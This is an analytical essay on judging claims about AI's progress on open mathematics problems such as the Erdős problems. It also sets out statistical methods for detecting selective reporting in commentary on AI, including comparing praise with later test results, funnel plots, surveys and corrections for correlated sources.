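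| Mathematicians found the answer technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| The answer addressed the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 | 1.9% |
| The solution was apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

The team could truthfully have announced technically correct answers to 63 open problems. But in 50 of them, the AI had answered a version of the question, often a trivial one, that missed Erdős's point. This is a second error that Lean can't detect, because it checks a proof against the statement it receives, even if that isn't the intended one. The number of apparently new solutions was also once nine, but it fell as people found earlier solutions.

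Feng and colleagues followed Tao's advice to emphasise the failures. They object that people who say AI is "accelerating science" often present only the cases where it saved time, and leave out the hours experts spend on wrong answers. In their project, mathematicians graded 200 answers to find 13 that addressed the intended question, or about 15 graded answers for each one found.

In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported that a proof-search agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős statements already written in Lean, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. But Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 statements included parts and variants of the same problems. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved four of those problems.

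The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. In its first round, in February 2026, publicly available AI systems offered proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable. For the second round, the organisers ran four systems themselves, and 30 expert referees judged the proofs without knowing which system had produced them. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system received a passing grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that one system alone got six or seven basically right.

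The rate is much higher for First Proof problems than for Erdős problems, largely because somebody had already found a short proof for every First Proof problem. An open problem may need a new idea.

### A list fixed in advance

For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty. All were open in August 2026, and a human who settled any of them could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none.

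Fixing the list beforehand, like registering a drug trial, prevents anyone from quietly dropping the failures. The fixed budget also makes the cost clear and lets readers compare models. Adamczewski and Bloom applied the limit even when that lowered the score. They accidentally let Astra spend nearly twice the limit because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices. Astra used $405 to disprove a conjecture that Erdős had made around 1931, and they left that result out of the 3%.

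A fixed list doesn't make the problems representative. Bloom calls the selection "very personal and subjective", and seven of the conjectures are about one topic, Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which different pairs always have different sums). Because Bloom looked for difficult problems, the score is weak evidence of how AI would do on an ordinary research question. The test also can't measure how original a proof is. As solutions become public, later models may learn them in training, although researchers can then drop those problems.

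The score also depends on the number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, and Astra settled five conjectures at least once. It settled one in all six attempts and another in all four, so the original two successes were not flukes. But it settled two others in only one of three attempts each, so a test with a single attempt would usually miss them.

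Those five solutions cost more than $220,000 including the failed attempts, or over $44,000 each. The cheapest successful attempt cost $47, so an enthusiast could truthfully say that AI had settled a famous mathematician's problem for that amount, while a sceptic could cite the equally accurate average of $44,000. In the main test, the average was about $10,000.

Requiring formal proofs may make AI look less able than it is. In an ordinary paper, a mathematician can cite a known theorem in one line. In a Lean proof, the AI has to prove that theorem from scratch unless somebody has already added it to Lean's library. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example, an 18-page AI proof that became 1.2 million lines of Lean. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it.

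*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October. The count includes solutions by anyone, human or AI, with any budget and any number of attempts, so it should not be read as a score of 25%. Many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### The October release and its denominator

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, and this time it also disclosed that it had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore produced a full or partial result on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of full solutions among these results at 63%, or about 6% of the problems tried.

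*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. Hidden human help is therefore less of a concern than it was with earlier announcements. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average, but that average covers only the successes. If the failed attempts took just as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for every problem on which it got a result.

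Outsiders can check the proofs, but they have to trust OpenAI about the figure of 4,000. The model is not public, and Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined. The article also reports that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, so the three-hour figure does not indicate what the hardest problems cost.

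### What one proof settles

These doubts don't affect the claim that AI can solve important open problems. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. In July Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a system of polynomial equations is reversible.

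Two results in theoretical computer science followed, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both in 2026 blog posts. *The Mathocalypse* reports OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is impractical to compute. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* covers the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November. These proofs show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers.

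OpenAI and Anthropic profit when people think highly of AI, but that doesn't weaken these proofs. One verified success shows that a thing can be done, even if it followed a thousand failures and the person announcing it has never criticized AI. A proof can't show whether a person or an AI found it, but the FrontierMath Erdős runs help answer that question because they produced solutions without human guidance.

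One success is very weak evidence that an AI will solve the next problem. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" and put the cost of the tokens (the units of text an AI processes) needed to find them at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Ten results would take about 110 problems at the 9% rate of the October release, and about 340 at Astra's 3%. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid, but it would matter to a mathematician deciding whether to pay for the system.

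A system that is right once in 20 attempts could still be useful if software can reject its wrong answers. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for solving an important problem, and the proof checker Lean rejects failed attempts without taking up anyone's time. Without such a checker, experts have to find the errors themselves, and the same system could be a nuisance. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, said that AI would come up with a confident solution 90% of the time, and most of those in the first round were wrong.

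### Low success rates and low expectations

Attention to failures can also mislead. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) treated OpenAI's October 2025 blunder as a sign that the company's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". Seven months after the blunder, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Although the blunder was good evidence that OpenAI's staff had been careless, it was weak evidence of how fast the company's models would improve.

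In February 2026 Scientific American wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math", but it did so three months later. In an interview published in December 2025, the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), he reported that the leading models were better than he was at some tasks.

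Part of the trouble is that a success rate can stay low while the problems get harder.

| AI system and test | Kind of problem | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | All Erdős problems listed as open | 1.9% |
| Proof-search agent, reported May 2026 | Open Erdős statements available in Lean | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | 68 of the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems | 3% |
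| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems from across mathematics | 9% |

The percentages showed almost no progress between December and August, but the solutions themselves improved. Feng and colleagues thought that none of Aletheia's four new solutions deserved its own research paper, and that some were at the level of student exercises. Either of Astra's two new solutions would have been worth a paper in a high-level journal.

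In January 2026, Tao estimated that the AI tools then available could solve about 1% to 2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help. This fits the early counts well. It becomes a mistake only when someone quotes it months later or uses it to predict what new models will do.

Sceptics seem to have been surprised. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes even the most adamant sceptics of AI in mathematics as shocked by the October release, though its author admits to "enthusiasm" about AI and may have welcomed their reaction. Scepticism about the early results was not necessarily mistaken. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto complained in February 2026 that parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result so far. He also told Scientific American that he had expected public models to produce two or three clearly correct solutions in First Proof's first round; two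 held up.

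## How to detect selection in public commentary

OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 attempted problems lets readers compare its successes with the number of attempts. Commentators hardly ever publish such a figure, so an outsider who suspects them of selective omission has to look for signs of it in what they do publish. Five tests can help, but they need records that most readers don't keep, and all of them can cast suspicion on someone who has done nothing wrong.

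Counting statements is more reliable than trusting impressions. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* reports a count of statements in television news reports from late spring and early summer 2008, which found that 72% of those about Barack Obama were negative, compared with 57% of those about John McCain. Many people thought that year that American journalists were going easier on Obama. The article also mentions the hostile media effect, a theory that ardent supporters of a cause will see coverage as slanted towards the other side. People who love or hate AI are probably prone to this too.

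### Does praise depend on quality?

An informative commentator praises strong systems more often than weak ones. To check this, an analyst lists every system that the commentator gave a verdict on and that independent testers later judged. Before looking at the verdicts, the analyst should define "strong" and "weak", for example as scoring above or below the median for that year's systems.

Suppose the list contains 50 strong systems and 50 weak ones.

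| Commentator | Praised, of 50 strong systems | Praised, of 50 weak systems | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 49 | 45 | 0.20 |
| Discriminating reviewer | 40 | 15 | 0.0000008 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The enthusiast criticised six systems, five of them weak. There are 1,192,052,400 ways to pick six systems out of 100. In 15,890,700 of them all six are weak, and in 105,938,000 exactly one is strong:

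(15,890,700 + 105,938,000) / 1,192,052,400 = 0.102

Splits just as uneven in the other direction have the same probability, which brings the p-value to 0.20. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance, so the enthusiast's record can't be distinguished from that of someone who praises 94% of systems regardless of quality. The reviewer's record would arise by chance less than once in a million.

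In this test, finding no difference between the rates of praise for strong and weak systems is suspicious, but any short record can produce that result. If the enthusiast really praises 98% of strong systems and 90% of weak ones, a list of this length would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 19% of the time. The same percentages over 100 systems of each kind would give a p-value of 0.03.

This uncertainty matters most when the enthusiast criticises something. If the rates of praise are known to be 98% and 90%, that criticism would lower a reader's belief in a system from 50% to 17%, as calculated earlier. If the true rate is 94% for both kinds of system, it should not lower the reader's belief. 100 verdicts are too few to tell these two cases apart.

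The test applies the same standard to sceptics, so a sceptic who praised five of the strong systems and one of the weak ones would also have a p-value of 0.20.

Independent evaluations are the scarcest part of the data. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) finds that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of 49,865 pairings of an AI model with a benchmark. That party is often the developer. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that developers often publish their evaluations selectively, and that outside researchers have reported lower scores than developers on some benchmarks. An analyst who judges commentators against developers' scores could therefore mistake someone who repeats press releases for a discerning reviewer.

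The list of verdicts should include only those published before the independent results, because a later verdict may show only that the commentator had read those results. A commentator may also have good reason to praise a system that did badly on general tests, if it is good at the one job the commentator uses it for.

### What did the commentator pass over?

Some commentators never write about weak systems, which leaves nothing to compare. The analyst then has to list the events that an informed commentator in that field would normally mention, and count the ones this commentator left out. The list must include successes as well as failures, and the analyst has to finish it before reading the commentary.

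Suppose the list has 20 notable successes and 20 equally notable failures of AI coding tools from one year. One commentator mentions 14 of the successes and five of the failures, a gap that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Another mentions five of each. Both left out 15 failures, but the second commentator also left out 15 successes, which reflects commenting less often rather than favouring successes.

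It is safer to take the events from a list that someone else compiled. *Fair and Balanced?*, a study of media bias, describes earlier work by Baum and Groeling, who tracked which stories from news agencies such as Reuters were published. For AI in mathematics, the databases of failed attempts could supply the failures.

The political scientist Tim Groeling found an even better list for American television in the presidential approval polls that ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox News commission. The networks decide which of their own results to broadcast, so Groeling compared the polls with the evening news from January 1997 to February 2008. According to Scientific American, CBS was 35% less likely to report a five-point drop in Bill Clinton's approval than a similar rise, and 33% more likely to report a drop than a rise for George W. Bush. Fox's *Special Report* was 67% less likely to report a rise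 than a drop for Clinton, and 36% more likely to report a rise than a drop for Bush. The statistical strength of the evidence varied between networks.

Whether an analyst detects selection can depend on which events they check. In *Partisan Bias in Economic News* (Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder, 2007), newspapers that tended to endorse Democrats gave high unemployment more coverage under a Republican president than under a Democratic one, compared with newspapers that tended to endorse Republicans. Stories about inflation, the budget deficit and the trade deficit showed no such pattern, so an analyst who checked only inflation coverage would have missed the bias. Similarly, checking commentators' coverage of AI safety incidents alone could give a different result from checking their coverage of failed AI products.

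An analyst can also detect real selection but mistake its motive. Researchers writing on OUPblog compared the polls that six American networks aired in the last five months of the 2008 presidential campaign with all the polls available. The networks favoured polls that showed a close race, although Obama led consistently. A preference for drama explains this pattern better than partisanship does, but someone looking only for partisanship might have concluded that the networks were helping McCain. Similarly, an AI commentator who posts only surprises will leave out both routine failures and routine successes. Including routine events of both kinds in the list helps to distinguish a preference for surprises from a preference for good news.

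Two searches for selective reporting in AI research have found none. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) examines 1,122 reports of how an AI method performed, to see whether authors were less likely to give computing costs when the method had done no better than the alternative. It found no significant difference (p = 0.81). This is some evidence against that kind of omission, but the test could miss authors who left out the cost of an accurate method because it was very expensive.

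*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated abilities on two sets of benchmarks. The first set contains benchmarks for which a leading developer had published at least one score of its own, and the second contains the rest. If developers trained for particular benchmarks or published only flattering scores, their models should look better on the first set. The difference was not statistically significant. However, one published score was enough to put a benchmark in the first set, so the comparison can't detect whether a developer that usually reports a benchmark left it out for one disappointing model.

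### Do public statements match a survey?

An analyst can measure selection into speaking across a group without judging anyone's honesty. The analyst chooses a population, such as everyone who published at a particular conference, asks a random sample of it a question, and collects what members of the same population have said publicly on that question. If 25% of the sample expect AI to do a certain job by 2030 but 50% of the public speakers do, people who expect it are three times as likely to speak publicly as people who don't.

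AI Impacts gives several reasons to trust the survey more than public statements. People who have agreed to take part answer by default, whereas they usually need a reason to make a public statement, such as having something surprising to say. They also agree to take part before they see most of the questions, and answering takes much less effort than writing a book. Because the answers are anonymous, respondents aren't rewarded for being associated with a view. AI Impacts used this kind of comparison to estimate that the bias is less than a decade. Michael and colleagues' survey of language researchers, which asked respondents to guess their colleagues' opinions, allows a similar comparison with less work, because nobody has to collect public statements.

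The speakers' answers and the survey answers must come from the same months and concern the same question. Wording alone moved the median date in Grace and colleagues' survey by 17 years, which is more than the gap AI Impacts estimated. Survey non-response can also produce a difference, even when the speakers are typical of the population.

Even a real difference has two possible explanations. Optimists may speak publicly more often, or the same people may sound more optimistic in public than on an anonymous form. The survey can distinguish between these if it also includes a question on whether respondents have spoken publicly about AI in the past year. If the speakers' anonymous answers match everyone else's, the difference comes from people sounding more optimistic in public.

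None of this shows that the speakers are wrong, since those who talk most about a question may have studied it most.

### Funnel plots and selection models

Medical researchers use funnel plots to detect missing studies without knowing what they contained. Each study is a dot, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance) on the vertical axis. Large studies, which have small standard errors, sit close together at the top, and small studies spread out below them. If nothing is missing, the dots usually form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. When researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished, one of the bottom corners is empty.

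Egger and colleagues turned this picture into a calculation in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test* (1997). They divided each study's effect by its standard error and fitted a straight line:

effect / standard error = a + b × (1 / standard error)

Without asymmetry, *a* should be close to zero. Suppose three trials of an AI tool have standard errors of 2, 5 and 10 percentage points and report average time savings of 12%, 15% and 20%. Then *a* is 1 and *b* is 10, so the reported saving grows by one point for every extra point of standard error. An infinitely large trial would have a standard error of zero, so its predicted saving is 10%.

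Egger and colleagues found asymmetrical plots in 38% of 37 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones) from leading medical journals, and in 13% of 38 from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. They also compared each of eight meta-analyses with a large trial on the same question. Three of the four meta-analyses that had exaggerated the effect had asymmetrical plots, compared with none of the four that agreed with the large trial.

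Asymmetry can also have causes other than selective publication. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues point out in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* that early, small trials may enrol high-risk patients, who benefit more from treatment. Similarly, the first small trials of an AI tool may use the tasks that suit it best. The paper also describes small trials that suggested intravenous magnesium saved lives after heart attacks, until a very large trial found no benefit. Unpublished studies probably weren't the whole explanation, because many of the favourable small results were not statistically significant and would not have been published if significance were required. Poorer methods in the small trials or improvements in ordinary care could account for the difference.

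Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for funnel plot asymmetry when there are fewer than ten studies or when all the studies are of similar size. Even with ten or more studies of varying sizes, the tests often miss real bias.

Selection models estimate how strongly publication depends on results. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows how to do this with replications, in which researchers repeat a published experiment on new people. If journals published everything, a significant original followed by an insignificant replication would be as common as the reverse. If the first pattern instead occurred in 60 pairs and the reverse in two, significant results would be 60 / 2 = 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Andrews and Kasy estimated that the actual ratio was over 30 for experiments in economics and psychology.

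The method gives only this ratio, so it can't show whether journals publish 90% of significant results and 3% of the rest, or 30% and 1%. The ratio is enough to correct the published estimates, because the bias depends on nothing else.

Instead of replications, a second version uses the variation in standard errors across studies, much as a funnel plot does. It assumes that true effects are unrelated to study size. Using this version, Andrews and Kasy found that studies in which minimum wages significantly reduced employment were about three times as likely to be published as studies with insignificant results. In studies of mass treatment for intestinal worms, results without a significant effect on children's weight seemed more likely to be published, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no selection.

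Opinion pieces seldom meet the assumptions of either method. A post that calls a chatbot brilliant contains no estimated effect or standard error, so there is nothing to plot. Audience size can't replace study size, because a post doesn't become more accurate when more people read it. Both methods also treat studies as independent, but fifty posts may all react to one demonstration. Commentators don't share a threshold like statistical significance that decides what they publish.

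When one commentator tests a system that another has praised, the test is similar to a replication. Andrews and Kasy's method may still fail on such tests if commentators publish them only when they debunk the original claim. People have little reason to post that they tried a widely praised prompt and it worked as described.

The methods would suit more disciplined reports, in which users state how often a tool succeeded and how many times they tried it. With many such reports, an analyst could plot success rates against the number of attempts. If reports based on five attempts were much more favourable than those based on 100, that would suggest that people with poor results from a few attempts had not reported them.

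### Are corrections as prominent as claims?

A speaker who wants readers to have an accurate picture should give a correction about as much prominence as the original claim. To test this, an analyst can list claims that a commentator or company later withdrew, or that others showed to be wrong, and record where each claim appeared, whether and how soon a correction followed, and whether the correction appeared in the same place. Archived copies are essential because people delete posts. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of theirs after Bloom objected to the claim about ten Erdős problems, and a later search of their accounts would find neither the error nor much of a correction.

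*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes two cases that such a list would include. Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 with strongLlama benchmark results. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said in an interview that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI advertised its o3 model partly through its score on FrontierMath, a benchmark it had paid to have created. It had agreed with the benchmark's maker to keep the partnership secret until o3's release.

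These are only examples, and nobody seems to have measured the prominence of corrections across AI commentary. A useful count would compare how prominently commentators correct errors in each direction. Suppose a commentator corrected eight claims that were too favourable to AI and four that were too unfavourable. The commentator gave all four corrections that made AI look better their own posts, but did so for only two of the eight that made it look worse. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06 for this difference, so 12 corrections may be too few to rule out chance.

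Readership is a bad measure of a correction's prominence, because corrections are usually less exciting than claims and spread less even when the speaker does everything possible to publicise them. A better comparison uses what the speaker controls, such as placement, headline and delay. A high number of corrections is not in itself a bad sign, since a commentator who never corrects anything may be careful or just stubborn.

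### Using language models to judge tone

One person can read 100 statements in an afternoon, so the list of 50 strong and 50 weak systems needs no automation, but comparing hundreds of commentators requires it. Language models are now good enough to do much of the work. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 cheap models on sorting 1,000 invented social media posts about research into categories such as genuine praise, genuine critique and sarcastic critique. The best models matched the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time, at a cost of a few dollars for 50,000 posts. The reference labels came from three more powerful models, and Haman kept only posts on which all three agreed, so real posts would be harder to classify.

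On average, the 59 models recognised only 52% of sarcastic critiques, but at least 93% of posts in every other category. One sarcastic post used the words "genuinely thrilled" about a finding that disappeared when the researchers left out one participant. Only 12 models recognised the sarcasm, and the others labelled it genuine praise. The best models made almost no such mistakes, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

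Errors like these can distort the comparison between strong and weak systems and make a sarcastic sceptic look like an enthusiast. The discriminating reviewer criticised 35 of the weak systems. If 20 of those verdicts were sarcastic and a model misclassified half of them as praise, the reviewer would appear to have praised 25 weak systems instead of 15.

People disagree about tone as well. For *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), an analysis of news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, two people independently labelled 153 items. Their agreement was 0.37 when they chose between positive, neutral and negative, and 0.78 with only two categories, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study's language model matched the two-way tone labels that people had settled on 89% of the time, but it missed about 17% of the items that assigned blame.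 A model that misses criticism of AI in the same way will make commentators look more favourable to AI than they are.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue that many apparent errors are ambiguities. They and 13 language models applied the same instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their agreement with one another averaged 0.61 on a similar scale, and 12 of the models had agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. Models and people tended to disagree about the same texts. The researchers were not trained for these tasks, so a practised team might have agreed more.

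The researchers agreed more when the questions were precise. They agreed well on whether a text contained negative campaigning (0.87), but no better than chance on whether its language was emotive (−0.02). Clearer instructions for one difficult task raised their agreement from 0.27 to 0.64. For an analyst of AI commentary, "Does the author say the system failed at a task?" is therefore a better question than "Is the author enthusiastic?"

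Nakamura and colleagues also suggest reporting a range instead of forcing a label on ambiguous texts. If 12 of a commentator's 50 verdicts on weak systems are clearly favourable, 30 are clearly unfavourable and eight could be either, then between 24% and 40% of the verdicts are favourable.

Accurate labels can still lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used 18 models to label texts for 37 tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels, and the share approached 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05. Most of the errors were failures to find a real difference. Newer models probably do better, but they may not remove another problem. By choosing among models and wordings of the instructions, Baumann and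 colleagues could produce a false "significant" difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed. An analyst should therefore choose the model and wording before seeing any results, and check a random sample by hand. In their tests, 100 human labels used alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, less often than human and model labels combined without a statistical correction.

Language models may also be biased about AI in particular. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), all 11 models tested overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the predicted salary by about 10%. Trabelsi and colleagues didn't study judgements of tone, so it is a guess that the bias extends to those judgements. An analyst can check by replacing "AI" and product names with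 "the tool" and seeing whether the model's labels change.

### How the analyst can create the bias

All these tests assume that the analyst chose whom to study without regard to what they said, and this assumption is easy to violate. Suppose 100 commentators each give ten verdicts, with a coin toss deciding whether each is favourable or unfavourable. About five of them will have at least eight favourable verdicts. An analyst who looks for the most one-sided commentators will find these five, report that 82% of their verdicts are favourable, and conclude that AI commentary is biased towards enthusiasm, even though the same five would average 50% on their next ten verdicts.

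An analyst can avoid selection bias by choosing people using a rule that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as including everyone who spoke at a certain conference. To study enthusiasts in particular, the analyst can identify them from one set of statements and use a later set for the test.

Rules for recording statements can also bias a sample. AI Impacts found several predictions in the MIRI dataset that human-level AI was 70 years away. They came from a group who had apparently been asked whether it would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The dataset included those who answered "within 70 years" and left out the others. If the question had been about 30 years, the same people would have been recorded as predicting 30 years. An analyst who searches for posts containing the word "breakthrough" is likely to leave out sceptical commentators in a similar way.

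Changes in who speaks can also look like changes of opinion. In *How to rig a polling average*, Morris describes polling averages that don't correct for some pollsters' constant lean towards one side. When those pollsters publish more often, the average shows "phantom swings" although the public hasn't changed its mind. Suppose 95% of AI enthusiasts' posts are favourable, compared with 20% of sceptics' posts. In a month with ten posts from each group, 57.5% of all posts are favourable. If a new model comes out and the enthusiasts write 30 posts while the sceptics still write ten, the figure rises to 76%, although nobody's opinion of AI has improved. Comparing each commentator's posts with their own earlier record would show no change.

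## How to adjust the weight given to a statement

A reader who finds signs of selection in someone's commentary has reason to give that person's next statement less weight, but not to ignore it, because the speaker may still know something useful. How precisely the reader can adjust the weight depends on what data they have about the speaker.

### When the speaker has a record

An analyst can also calculate likelihood ratios from the verdicts on 50 strong and 50 weak systems collected to test for selection. In the earlier example, the enthusiast's ratio of 0.20 for criticism is based on only six critical verdicts, one on a strong system and five on weak ones. One more criticism of a strong system would have doubled the ratio.

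Shrinkage allows for this by pulling an estimate from a small sample towards a cautious starting value. The simplest version adds one to each of the four counts, as if the commentator had praised one more strong system and one more weak one, and criticised one more of each. The table applies this to the enthusiast, the discriminating reviewer and a sceptic who praised five strong systems and one weak one. Belief starts at 50% in every row.

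| Verdict | Ratio from raw counts | Ratio after adding one | Belief from raw counts | Belief after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast praises | 1.09 | 1.09 | 52% | 52% |
| Enthusiast criticises | 0.20 | 0.33 | 17% | 25% |
| Reviewer praises | 2.67 | 2.56 | 73% | 72% |
| Reviewer criticises | 0.29 | 0.31 | 22% | 23% |
| Sceptic praises | 5.00 | 3.00 | 83% | 75% |
| Sceptic criticises | 0.92 | 0.92 | 48% | 48% |

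Shrinkage makes the most difference to the enthusiast's criticism and the sceptic's praise, because these are the rarest verdicts. They are still evidence, but weaker evidence than the raw counts suggest. Shrinkage also prevents a handful of cases from producing certainty. If the enthusiast had criticised five weak systems and no strong ones, the raw ratio would be zero, and the next criticism would seem to prove a system weak. Adding one to each count makes the ratio 0.17, which lowers the belief that the system is strong to 14%.

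A reader who has records for many commentators can improve the estimate for any one of them by shrinking it towards the average. Suppose commentators on average praise 70% of strong systems and 50% of weak ones. The reader could add ten imaginary systems of each kind to the enthusiast's record, counting seven of the strong ones and five of the weak ones as praised. The enthusiast would then have criticised 4 of 60 strong systems and 10 of 60 weak ones, a ratio of 0.40. The more alike commentators are, the more imaginary systems the reader should add.

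If the speaker has no record, the simple version gives a ratio of one, so their verdict changes nothing. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar default when weighting tournament forecasters by past accuracy. Newcomers get a score of 0.75, which anyone could earn by answering 50% to every question. Forecasters with better scores count as helpful, and those with worse scores count as harmful.

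### When many similar people agree

Suppose 20 enthusiasts with the same record all praise a new system. Each one's praise has a likelihood ratio of 1.09, and multiplying the 20 ratios gives about 5.6, which would raise belief from 50% to 85%. Multiplying is correct only if their mistakes are independent, but they may have watched the same demonstration and read one another's posts.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If there are *n* sources and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the smaller number is:

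effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 enthusiasts count as 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones. Their combined ratio is 1.09 to the power of 1.9, or about 1.18, which raises belief only to 54%. A thousand enthusiasts would barely raise it further, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is two.

The 54% is approximate. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives the same adjustment for experts who state probabilities, assuming that their log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) follow bell curves. But praise and criticism are yes-or-no verdicts, so the exact figure depends on why the enthusiasts agree.

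Suppose that half the time all 20 repeat one person's verdict, and otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between any two is then 0.5. If each praises 98% of strong systems and 90% of weak ones, the chance that all 20 praise a strong system is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.98²⁰, or 0.82. For a weak system it is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.90²⁰, or 0.51. The ratio is 1.6, which raises belief to 62%, more than 54% but far below 85%.

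Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between AI commentators' errors, but 0.5 is not an extreme guess. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models the reasons experts agree and finds that correlation between the pieces of information they use is central. In one experiment it cites, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies of sports and economic forecasters found correlations from 0.82 to 0.97. These are correlations between forecasts, which also agree when they are right, so the correlation between errors may be lower.

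Kohli (2026) measured correlated errors among AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

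Consulting a different kind of source helps more than consulting another of the same kind. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which tests AI judges on labels for online shopping products, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. If the errors of enthusiasts have a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 enthusiasts to 20 raises the effective number of independent sources only from 1.8 to 1.9. Adding a single commentator whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it by 1.

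### When speakers have answered test questions

Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that everyone shares. Suppose 20 enthusiasts estimate how much time an AI tool saves. They all tend to guess 10 percentage points too high, and each is typically off by another 15 points in a random direction. Averaging their estimates shrinks the random error to about 3 points but leaves the shared 10 points. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general result that averaging removes noise and "stops at what the judges share".

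To also remove the shared lean, an analyst has to measure it using questions with known answers. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) provides a model that separates three reasons why forecasters differ in accuracy. In its example, a researcher flips a fair coin twice and asks forecasters how likely it is that both flips came up heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should answer 25%.

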